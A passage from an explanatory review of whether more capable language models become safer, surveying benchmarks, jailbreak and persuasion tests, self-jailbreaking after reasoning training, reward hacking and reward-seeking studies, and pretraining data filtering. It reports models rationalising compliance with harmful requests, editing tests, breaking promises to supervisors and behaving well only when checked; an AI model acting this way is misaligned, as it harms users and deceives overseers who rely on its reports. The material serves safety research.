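The other negative results need more careful interpretation. The correlation for dangerous knowledge is almost true by definition, since a model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology. It reflects what models can write, whether or not they are willing to. Scores on the adventure games differed little between models, so that correlation reflects small differences in behavior. With 26 models, chance could easily produce a correlation of up to about 39% in either direction, and the correlations for the bias tests and two of the three jailbreak tests fall within that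 range.

The answer can also depend on the measure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues found that calibration had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy when measured by the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, but a 20.1% correlation when they used a measure that isolates calibration. A developer could therefore report a better Brier score as progress on safety when its model had only become more accurate.

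Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*, and found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were susceptible to it. They advise safety researchers to focus on problems that won't disappear as models improve. In effect, they accept that models become safer with capability in some respects, including factual accuracy, but not in others. However, the models they tested are more than two years old, and developers have since changed their training methods.

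### Advice for people with few options

Greater capability should improve safety most when nobody is trying to misuse the model and the danger comes from the model misunderstanding the user. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 messages from fictional people whose circumstances limit what they can do. In one, a foreign PhD student in the United States can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. The messages never state the obstacle outright, so the model has to infer it. A model that misses the travel ban may suggest an emergency visa that the student cannot get.

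Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on several points, including whether it showed an understanding of the situation, whether the user could do what it recommended, and how safe it would be to follow. The second score appears in the table as feasibility. The paper calls it "Capability", after an idea of the economist Amartya Sen, but it refers to what the user can do, not the model's skill.

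| Model | Understanding | Feasibility | Safety of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 3.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 2.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.87 | 2.92 | 2.95 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.59 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.97 | 1.97 | 2.04 |
| LFM2-24B | 2.11 | 1.51 | 1.91 |

Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that safety does not increase with capability. Their best evidence is that Opus's advice was much more feasible than Sonnet's but slightly less safe. No model averaged more than 3.08 for safety.

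The full results support a yes more strongly than this conclusion suggests. Across all 15 models, the published scores for understanding and safety correlate at about 0.96. Without the four weakest models, the correlation is still about 0.79. Some of this may be a halo effect, because one judge gave both scores and may have rated impressive answers higher on everything. But the models that understood people better generally gave them safer advice, although even the best advice was not very safe.

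The remaining errors often came from trusting institutions too much. When a North Korean teenager asked about a suspicious device, models recommended telling the local authorities. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1, the score for avoiding physical harm rose by 0.75 points, while the score for avoiding social harm, such as punishment by the user's family or employer, rose by only 0.23.

Stronger models also sounded more caring. GPT-6.1 scored 4.76 for tone, far above its score for safety, while the weakest models scored poorly on both. Someone in danger might reasonably but wrongly take a warm, well-informed reply from one of the strongest models as a sign that the advice is safe.

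### Larger models from the same family

Three recent studies compared models from the same family on requests that were harmful on purpose, and their results don't agree.

Models had almost reached the maximum score on older safety tests and might have seen the questions in training, so *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) uses new harmful prompts based on documented incidents involving AI. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of these prompts and the 27-billion-parameter model to 14.5%. With well over a thousand prompts, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The older tests barely showed it, with rates of 6.7% and 7.8%.

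Deniz and colleagues read answers to a separate set of adversarial prompts and found that the larger model often began with an ethical disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content in full. It may therefore have detected the problem and still complied. The smaller model may have seemed safer partly because it was less able, since a confused reply to a dangerous question can be mistaken for a safe one. On factual questions, it avoided false answers only 46.4% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the larger model.

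The larger Gemma also refused only 0.3% of harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones, compared with 3.7% for the smaller version. Youden's *J*, which accounts for both unsafe answers and refusals of harmless questions, fell from 0.90 for the small model to 0.85 for the large one, if every safe reply to a harmful prompt counts as a refusal. This decline is milder than when only unsafe answers are counted.

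*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that safety improved and then declined. It gave 19 reasoning models 1,128 harmful requests and examined both their written reasoning and their final answers. The table shows the overall safety scores, out of 100, for Alibaba's Qwen3 family and the share of answers that contained no explicit refusal.

| Qwen3 model | Overall safety | No explicit refusal |
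|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 37.1 | 99.2% |
| 4 billion | 64.6 | 54.0% |
| 14 billion | 71.0 | 59.5% |
| 32 billion | 69.8 | 46.2% |
| 30 billion, 3 billion active at once | 76.4 | 29.5% |
| 235 billion, 22 billion active at once | 54.0 | 79.6% |

Gao and colleagues attribute the largest model's drop in score to an "always-help" tendency. The model often treated malicious requests as if they had a legitimate experimental or theoretical purpose, and its answers were also easier to put into practice. This explanation fits the reasoning they observed, but the evidence for the drop comes from a single model. DeepSeek's R1 series showed no such drop, with scores rising from 33.8 for the smallest version to 51.4 for the largest. Alibaba may also have trained its largest model differently from its smaller ones. In addition, part of the overall score rewards long answers with long sentences,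 which have no obvious connection with safety.

Users can switch Qwen3's reasoning on or off, which allows a cleaner comparison because the parameters stay the same. Switching it on made the medium-sized models safer but the smallest and largest ones riskier. Longer reasoning evidently doesn't help a model that is too weak to use it well. The result for the largest model is harder to explain, but it may have used its reasoning to find ways to be helpful.

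The most encouraging results come from *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao et al., 2026), which tested models that accept both images and text on 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in ten languages. The rate of unsafe answers fell from 53.8% in the Qwen2 generation to 46.5% in Qwen2.5 and 31.3% in Qwen3. Within the Qwen2.5 generation, the rate fell from 54.8% with 3 billion parameters to 38.2% with 7 billion. The models hardly became more cautious with harmless requests, refusing fewer than 2% of them in every generation.

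Size can't explain the improvement between generations, since all these models had between 2 and 8 billion parameters and the average size barely changed. Alibaba must have changed the training. Better general training and better safety training could each have contributed. MiniCPM-V-4.5, a model from another developer, was strong for its size but gave unsafe answers more than half the time.

The gains were also smaller outside English and Chinese. When the harmful part of the request was in the text, the share of unsafe answers in those two languages fell from 67.8% to 23.8% over the three generations. In the other eight languages it fell from 70.3% to 35.7%, so the gap grew from 2.5 points to 11.9. This suggests that greater understanding is not enough to produce refusal, because a model able to follow a harmful request in Finnish would then refuse it about as often as the same request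 in English. Shi and colleagues suspect that developers do less safety training in the other languages.

When the harmful content was in the picture, however, the models were on average slightly safer in the other eight languages, giving unsafe answers 31.7% of the time, compared with 34.4% in English and Chinese. Shi and colleagues think this is because the models often misunderstood the picture. In one case, a model asked in Arabic misread an image about malicious software and wrote something harmless and irrelevant. They expect this accidental protection to disappear as models improve, which is a good reason to distrust low unsafe rates from any weak model, including the small Gemma.

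Results for AI agents, which act through software tools as well as writing text, are similarly mixed. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) found that models that produced better plans also tended to take more harmful actions when manipulated, although the reasoning model Qwen3 took the fewest of the eight models tested.

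### Seeing through a disguise

The clearest prediction of the view that capability makes models safer is that stronger models will handle disguised harmful requests more safely, because they should be better at working out what someone really wants. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that 15 models avoided fulfilling a harmful aim 95% to 100% of the time on average when the request stated it, but only about 42% to 55% of the time when they had to infer it.

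The models could usually work out comparable harmless aims, so a failure to understand the material can't explain most of this gap. But a model can work out what someone wants without noticing that it is harmful. With little reasoning, gpt-oss-20b failed to recognise the harm in 72.7% of cases and recognised it but helped anyway in 20.3%. With the most reasoning, these figures fell to 13.0% and 10.0%, and the share of safe answers rose from 7% to 76%.

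These figures support both sides. In most of the failures, the model did not recognize the problem, and thinking for longer corrected most of these, as we would expect if greater capability makes models safer. But in a tenth of cases, the model noticed the problem and still gave harmful help, so better recognition alone would not have made it safe. Fu and colleagues also caution that the written reasoning can't be used to establish why the model became safer.

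In *SafeRBench*, models that more often recognised bad intent gave much less risky answers, with a rank correlation of −0.95. This is weaker evidence that recognition leads to refusal than it may appear, because Gao and colleagues counted a model as aware of the intent only if it identified the user's aim before turning towards a safe alternative. The measure therefore already includes some of the safe behaviour it is supposed to predict.

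The results differed by subject. In cybersecurity and privacy, models often recognised the malicious intent but still gave the answers that were easiest to put into practice. On questions about ethics and social safety, recognising that intent was much more likely to lead to a harmless answer. Perhaps models are more inclined to help with technical requests because these resemble the ordinary programming work they learn to complete.

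### Persuading people towards harmful acts

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has tested whether models are willing to comply with harmful requests. Its test largely avoids the question of whether they recognise the harm, because the harmful requests are obviously harmful. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) instructed models to persuade a simulated user of each of 600 statements, ranging from "cake is better than pie" to the claim that the user should abduct people for ransom. Another model then judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade.

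The test measures whether a model attempts persuasion, not whether it succeeds, since researchers can't ethically try to talk real people into kidnapping. Kowal and colleagues argue that attempts still matter because a very low success rate would be serious for crimes like these. In August 2025, even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, attempted persuasion on about 30% of the clearly harmful topics.

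Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated their test on newer models six months later in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 now almost never tried to persuade anyone of the clearly harmful statements. Gemini 3 Pro tried nearly every time, including on mass murder, human trafficking and child sexual abuse. Its less capable predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had done so in 35% of cases. The instructions included two sentences telling the model that this was a research study and that it should persuade as if its life depended on it. Without those sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time.

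Gemini 3 Pro could very likely identify these statements as harmful. Leading models almost always refuse when someone asks directly for help with a crime, and this test differs mainly in asking the model to persuade somebody else to commit it. The most likely explanation is that Google's refusal training covered the first kind of request but not the second. A person who understood why the first was wrong would see that the second was wrong too, but the model's refusals did not extend to requests for persuasion.

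Gemini 3 Pro attempted harmful persuasion less often when it reasoned more, about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on its high setting. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted it on any setting.

Size did not predict willingness either. Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller and cheaper model, was less willing than Gemini 3 Pro, but in the 2-series Flash was more willing than Pro. Willingness rose and fell across the year's Gemini Pro releases with no overall trend. Kowal and colleagues conclude that reliably low rates take a concerted effort in post-training and testing. They didn't have access to the companies' training records, but a steady effect of capability would not produce such erratic results.

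GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the two models that did well, refused to promote conspiracy theories only 15% to 20% of the time. Each model had the same understanding of the world in both kinds of topic, so the difference in refusals probably reflects what its developer chose to restrict.

### Capability or investment?

The companies that can afford to train the strongest models can usually also afford large safety teams, and their customers and governments press them to have such teams. If stronger models turn out to be safer in any comparison between developers, either the capability or the investment in safety could be responsible.

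Comparing models from different developers can make capability appear to improve safety even when each developer's more capable model is less safe. In an invented example, developer X spends little on safety, and its two models score 40 and 50 for capability and give unsafe answers to 30% and 34% of harmful requests. Developer Y spends a great deal, and its models score 70 and 80 and give unsafe answers to 4% and 8%. Across all four models, the correlation between capability and the rate of unsafe answers is −0.89.

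A comparison across developers may also hide a real benefit of capability, if a company trains a very capable model and neglects its safety. Both kinds of company appear in the *SSP-Bench* results. The table gives the share of factual questions on which each model avoided a false answer, as a rough sign of capability, and then its results on harmful and harmless requests. The last column is *J*, calculated as for Gemma.

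| Model | No false answer | Safe reply to harmful request | Answered harmless request | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 68.0% | 96.1% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 96.9% | 92.8% | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.5 | 90.9% | 99.3% | 67.8% | 0.67 |
| Claude 4.5 | 91.8% | 93.2% | 96.8% | 0.90 |
| Grok 4 | 90.7% | 68.6% | 99.6% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 | 92.7% | 55.5% | 100.0% | 0.56 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were almost equally reliable on factual questions, but Gemini 3 gave unsafe replies to 44.5% of the harmful requests and GPT-5 to 3.1%. Fu's team found a similar difference with inferred aims. GPT-5.2 avoided fulfilling them 67% to 92% of the time, depending on the version of the test, and Gemini 3 Pro 10% to 48%. A factual quiz is a crude measure of capability, but these gaps are too wide to be explained by any plausible difference in capability between the two companies' leading models.

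OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models were much better than their older ones at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. GPT-5 refused far more harmful requests than GPT-4o. Claude 4.5 was somewhat less strict with harmful requests than Claude 3.5 but stopped refusing nearly a third of the harmless ones. Greater capability may have made both improvements easier, because developers can train a model to act on a fine distinction only if the model can detect it. But greater capability was not enough by itself, since Gemini 3 did not improve in the same way.

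The UK AI Security Institute's earlier conclusion, that safeguards depend more on effort than on capability, points the same way.

Comparing models within one family reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A developer may give its flagship model more safety training than a small one, or release the small one with less testing. Successive generations also differ in data and methods as well as capability. To separate the effect of capability from that of safety training, researchers have to train a single model to be more capable, without any safety training, and measure how its tendency to do harm changes.

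## What does training for capability alone do to a model's behaviour?

Suppose a team takes a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests, trains a copy of it on mathematics problems, and finds that the copy refuses only 30%. The two models have the same developer, size and earlier safety training, so apart from chance, only the mathematics training can explain the difference. If the team had compared two companies' models, any of those other factors might have explained it. If models became safer as they became more capable, the copy should have refused at least as often as the original.

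Such experiments also have weaknesses. Training is expensive, so researchers mostly run them on small models. The training can teach more than the intended skill. For example, worked mathematics problems may also teach a model to answer every question. Training the same skill in a different way might therefore have different side effects.

### Pretraining

A freshly pretrained model only continues text, so it has no settled way of handling harmful requests. If a developer then trains it only to follow instructions, it tends to comply with such requests, as the unmoderated Mistral model and the early version of GPT-4 did.

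The text used to pretrain a model can still affect its later behaviour. Much of that text is about AI, including stories in which computers turn on their makers and research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model playing an AI assistant behaves like the AI systems described in its training data. The study compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed mainly in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

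The researchers then gave the models 4,174 dilemmas, each with two actions to choose from. In one dilemma, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The added documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of the dilemmas. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether the effect would spread to them. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

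| What the model read about AI | Dilemmas similar to the added documents | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% shows little preference. The documents about bad behaviour barely changed that rate and had no effect on the other dilemmas. The documents about good behaviour had a large effect on both sets of dilemmas. Tice and colleagues call their results evidence of "self-fulfilling" alignment and misalignment. The lower rates after filtering support the idea that negative writing about AI somewhat increases misalignment, but the evidence that examples of good behaviour reduce it is much stronger.

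Capability can't explain these differences. After identical post-training, the model trained with good examples averaged 45% on seven capability tests, and the ordinary model averaged 49%. That small gap may be partly chance, because the team trained each model only once.

The effect persisted after post-training. With a system prompt encouraging good behaviour, the ordinary model still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on examples of good behaviour. Surprisingly, the model trained on more text about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one at this stage. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily target bad behaviour that a model already represents clearly.

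The dilemmas are quiz questions, so they don't show what a model would do with real tools or whether it would answer a harmful request. The post-training data included about 150,000 safety examples, mostly about misuse such as toxic or dangerous requests. Yet the model with good examples made misaligned choices slightly more often after this training than before it. Teaching a model to refuse bad requests evidently doesn't ensure that it will behave well when it makes its own decisions.

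### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Companies often *fine-tune* a finished chat model, meaning they train it further on a smaller set of examples to suit their own work. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that this could weaken refusal even when the examples were harmless and nobody intended to make the model less safe.

The usual explanation for why fine-tuning can weaken refusal is *catastrophic forgetting*, which Yong and Bach (2025) summarise in *Self-Jailbreaking*. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make the new answers more likely, and some of those parameters also support refusal. If the new examples contain no harmful requests, nothing in the training corrects an adjustment that happens to weaken refusal.

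In 2024, He, Xia and Henderson looked for the harmless examples that weaken a model's safety, and in 2025 Guan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a selection of unusual ones can weaken it severely. The choice of data and method may therefore matter more than whether a model is fine-tuned at all. This would fit the two medical versions of Llama described earlier, only one of which became much less safe.

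### Reasoning training

Reasoning models provide a more direct test, because their extra training is meant to make them more capable. Yong and Bach studied nine open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including models from DeepSeek, Microsoft and Nvidia. Their extra training covered subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. The researchers gave each reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart 313 undisguised harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark.

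The reasoning models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for their counterparts, which already had safety training. The grading was strict, since one useful detail in a mostly unhelpful answer counted as harmful, but the counterparts were graded the same way.

The effect appeared both in models that had learned by imitating worked solutions and in models trained by reinforcement learning alone. It also appeared with little training data. The s1.1 models, one of which was used in the safety tax experiments, had trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples.

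Yong and Bach found models inventing excuses in their written reasoning for complying with harmful requests. Asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model noted that this was a problem, then supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and helped, although the request had mentioned no such purpose. Other models supposed that a request was hypothetical or educational. The researchers call this *self-jailbreaking* because the model supplies the excuse that a person trying to get round its refusals might otherwise have offered. They searched the s1.1 training data for the common phrases in these excuses and found none, so the model had not simply copied them.

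The models could still recognise harmful requests, but the training had damaged the link between recognising harm and refusing. When asked to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, they answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time, so recognition in the previous section's formula stayed close to complete. Yet the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model gave harmful answers to 80.2% of requests, which means it refused only about a fifth of what it could recognise as harmful.

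### What changes inside the model

To see how this happened, Yong and Bach measured two directions in the models' internal states. They gave the original model opposite instructions, such as always to help or always to decline, and compared the internal states that resulted. This produced a direction *v* that points towards compliance. They found a second direction, for perceived harmfulness, by the same method. The extent to which a later internal state *h* points in either direction is roughly

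$$\text{score} = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

They then examined 102 cases of self-jailbreaking. After a sentence that made an excuse, the compliance score rose by an average of 3.1 and the harmfulness score fell by 2.9. When they had the model rewrite that sentence until it no longer made an excuse, the scores hardly moved (−0.2 and 0.1). When they strengthened the harmfulness direction just after an excuse, the model refused more often.

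This is good evidence that the excuses make compliance more likely, but they can't be the whole cause. The s1.1 model already had a strongly positive compliance score at the last word of the request, before it had written any reasoning or excuses, while its original version had a strongly negative one. Self-jailbreaking also appeared in only about 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so ordinary forgetting may account for many of the others.

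Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for the point at which a reasoning model loses its tendency to refuse. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that estimates from the internal state *h* whether the model is about to refuse:

$$P(\text{refusal}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from 256 examples of refusals and ordinary answers. The probe classified more than 95% of new examples correctly.

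In reasoning models with weak safety, the probability of refusal rose as the model thought about a harmful request, then stayed about as high as in better-protected models. It dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, where a fixed marker closes the reasoning. Models that refused more reliably, such as Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model, showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

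The team traced the drop to a small number of *attention heads*, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier text to later text. Turning off about 3% of the heads reduced harmful answers to below 10%. Yin and colleagues don't recommend this as a practical fix, because the same heads may be useful for other tasks.

The two accounts seem to disagree. Yong and Bach saw the balance shift during the reasoning, while Yin's team saw the refusal signal hold until the end. One possible reason is that Yin's team took its refusal examples from harmful requests and its ordinary answers from everyday conversations, so the probe may have learned partly to detect a harmful subject. That would keep its reading high throughout the reasoning, whether or not the model was going to refuse. The experiment with the attention heads is more convincing than the probe's readings because it changed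 the models' answers. Both studies indicate that the models still detected harm when they failed to refuse.

### Reinforcement learning on tasks

Much of the capability training at leading companies is now reinforcement learning on tasks with an automatic *grader*. For instance, a model might write a program and receive a reward if the program passes a set of tests. *Reward hacking* means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by editing the tests.

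In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that reward hacking in programming can lead to severe misalignment more generally. They taught a pretrained model about reward-hacking strategies through documents or prompts, then trained it on tasks that Anthropic uses to train its real models. The experiment shows that the problem can arise in realistic training, but because the researchers supplied the strategies, it doesn't show how often the problem would arise without their help.

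A model may also learn to please its grader without visibly cheating. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards helpful work, such a model acts like one whose goal is to help the user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) aims to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader and measuring how its behaviour changes.

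The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four *checkpoints*, copies saved at different points in a training run that made OpenAI's o3 more capable without any safety training. They fine-tuned one version of each checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents stating that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and that users preferred double ones. They fine-tuned a second version on documents stating the reverse. The choice makes no difference to how a program runs, so a model has little reason to choose one style over the other except to satisfy the grader or the user.

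Telling a model only about the grader would not have worked. In early trials, models assumed that if one authority liked a style, others would like it too. Setting the grader against the users removed this ambiguity. The researchers measured the difference between the two copies as

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

where $p_1$ is how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it and users prefer the alternative, and $p_2$ is how often it does so when their preferences are reversed. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

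The gap, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones whenever the grader was one of the two authorities. It changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented European law. The increase was clearest in two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain in the other two.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its programming task. According to the documents, either the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

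| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents about a grader that wanted results hardly changed its behaviour. The documents about a grader that wanted honesty made it mostly honest, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

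These results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Later checkpoints might have absorbed the documents better, although Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found none sufficient to explain the results. In December 2026, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* reported an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too different from o3's to produce it, or the method may not have worked on Olmo. Højmark's team had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had needed many adjustments to make the method reliable.

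Models that had learned to cheat provide more support. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open-weight models on coding tasks until they edited the tests instead of solving the problems. The one based on gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

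### Why training spreads habits that nobody chose

Reinforcement learning makes successful answers more common, along with whatever else those answers have in common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in the share of answers with some trait is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

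Here *z* is 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 for one that lacks it, *w* is how strongly training favours that answer, and the bars mark averages. The covariance is positive if training favours answers with the trait more strongly, on average, than answers without it.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers involve guessing what the grader checks, and that 60% of these pass, compared with 50% of the others. If each round of training favours answers in proportion to their pass rate, the share that involve guessing rises to 23.1% after one round and about 61% after ten, although nobody rewarded the guessing itself. Real training is less tidy, but Soubki and colleagues found that their version of this equation closely tracked changes in language models during reinforcement learning. The same process can also spread good habits, such as checking one's work.

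Training on varied tasks may favour reward-seeking in particular. In an invented example, a model can either use a trick that works on only one kind of task or work out what the grader wants, which works on every task. Each round of practice strengthens the trick by 2 units or the general strategy by 1. After 100 rounds on one kind of task, the trick has gained 200 units and the general strategy 100. If the developer spreads the same 100 rounds evenly over ten kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick gains only 20 units, while the general strategy still gains 100.

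*Physics of RL* hypothesises, based on a simplified mathematical model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help researchers test hypotheses like this one.

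Even if the hypothesis is right, variety won't always make models worse. Trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy, and it earns just as much reward as long as the grader is right. Reward-seeking earns more when the grader makes mistakes, because a model that tracks the grader will be rewarded for matching them. Better graders would reduce this advantage, but they wouldn't remove reward-seeking that a model had already learned.

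Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* argues that developers will increasingly get new capabilities from sources that make misalignment more likely, such as reinforcement learning on long tasks. This is a forecast rather than an experimental result. If it is right, capability and misalignment could rise together even if capability itself doesn't cause misalignment, because the same training would produce both.

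### Failures that refusal tests miss

Reward-seeking is a different problem from answering harmful requests. A model that explains how to steal card details complies too readily with a user who wants something harmful. When a model is asked to fix a program and edits the tests instead, the request is harmless, but the model puts satisfying its grader ahead of helping its user.

A compliance rate measures only the first kind of failure. It may even be misleading for a reward-seeking model, which could refuse every harmful request in a test because it expects the grader to reward refusal. The late o3 checkpoint's honesty similarly depended on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues did not test harmful requests, so whether refusals can also depend on such beliefs is an open question.

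Released models also show signs of the problem. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Using its standard agent set-up, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated.

### How much safety training a skilled model needs

The same experiments also support the more hopeful view that if a capable model already recognises harm, developers may need only a few examples to teach it to refuse.

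Yong and Bach retrained the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model from its original Qwen version, adding 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to the 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples. They did the same with a Llama model. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

| Model and training data | Direct harmful requests | Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1, reasoning only | 80.2% | 90.7% |
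| s1.1, with 50 safety examples | 4.9% | 19.7% |
| Llama, reasoning only | 81.7% | 94.1% |
| Llama, with 50 safety examples | 8.1% | 24.6% |

With safety examples added to its training, the s1.1 model did as well on mathematics and science tests as it had without them. In about 37% of the cases where it gave a safe answer, it still made excuses but no longer acted on them. The model remained vulnerable to jailbreaks, and a larger set of safety examples helped little more. Yong and Bach conclude that the training would also need to include disguised requests.

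This result is much better than the one Huang and colleagues got from training a larger s1.1 model on reasoned refusals. That model lost accuracy and still answered almost a third of harmful questions. The experiments used different tests and data, but the timing of the safety training may explain part of the difference. Huang's team tried to restore refusal after reasoning training had weakened it, while Yong and Bach included safety examples from the start, so their model may never have lost it.

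Developers can also repair a model afterwards with little data if they choose the examples well. Yin and colleagues used their probe to find the 700 examples, out of about 40,000, on which the tendency to refuse dropped most. They compared training on these with training on the full set, using a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek.

| Safety training | Harmful answers, direct requests | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning |
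|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 31.2% | 38.0% | 45.4% |
| All of about 40,000 examples | 1.0% | 1.0% | 42.9% |
| The 700 chosen examples | 3.0% | 6.0% | 44.7% |

The small set removed most of the harmful answers and reduced accuracy by less than a third as much as the full set did, though the full set was still safer.

Capability may not explain why so few examples were enough. The Qwen model behind s1.1 had already been through safety training, so the 50 examples may have preserved an existing habit of refusing rather than taught a new one. A fairer test would be to train weaker and stronger models that had never learned to refuse on the same few examples, and see whether the stronger ones learned more.

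Greater capability could also make safety training less effective against reward-seeking. A model that is good at predicting its grader can score well by learning when to behave, without becoming more trustworthy when it isn't being checked. Højmark and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. It has some early support from work in 2025, where training against deceptive behaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

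## Can harmful skill be removed while useful skill stays?

Refusal training leaves a model's harmful skills in place, and later training can weaken the refusals, as it did in the s1.1 reasoning models. A developer could instead try to remove the harmful skill, or keep it away from people who would misuse it. Whether removal can work depends on how separate the harmful skill is from the useful one.

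### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

The simplest way to keep a model ignorant of a subject is to leave the relevant text out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help someone build a weapon. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text.

The filter had two stages. Software first searched every document for technical terms, such as "pathogen", which a language model had collected from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents passed this stage. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it labeled hazardous. Together, the two stages took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the term search caught. These made up about 8% of the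 pretraining documents and included many harmless ones.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall.

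They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on 305 million tokens (small pieces of text) about hazardous biology. The models still substantially resisted learning it after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as defences added after pretraining had lasted.

How reassuring this is depends on the attacker. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get than computing time, because the datasets and test questions they drew on cost over $200,000 to make.

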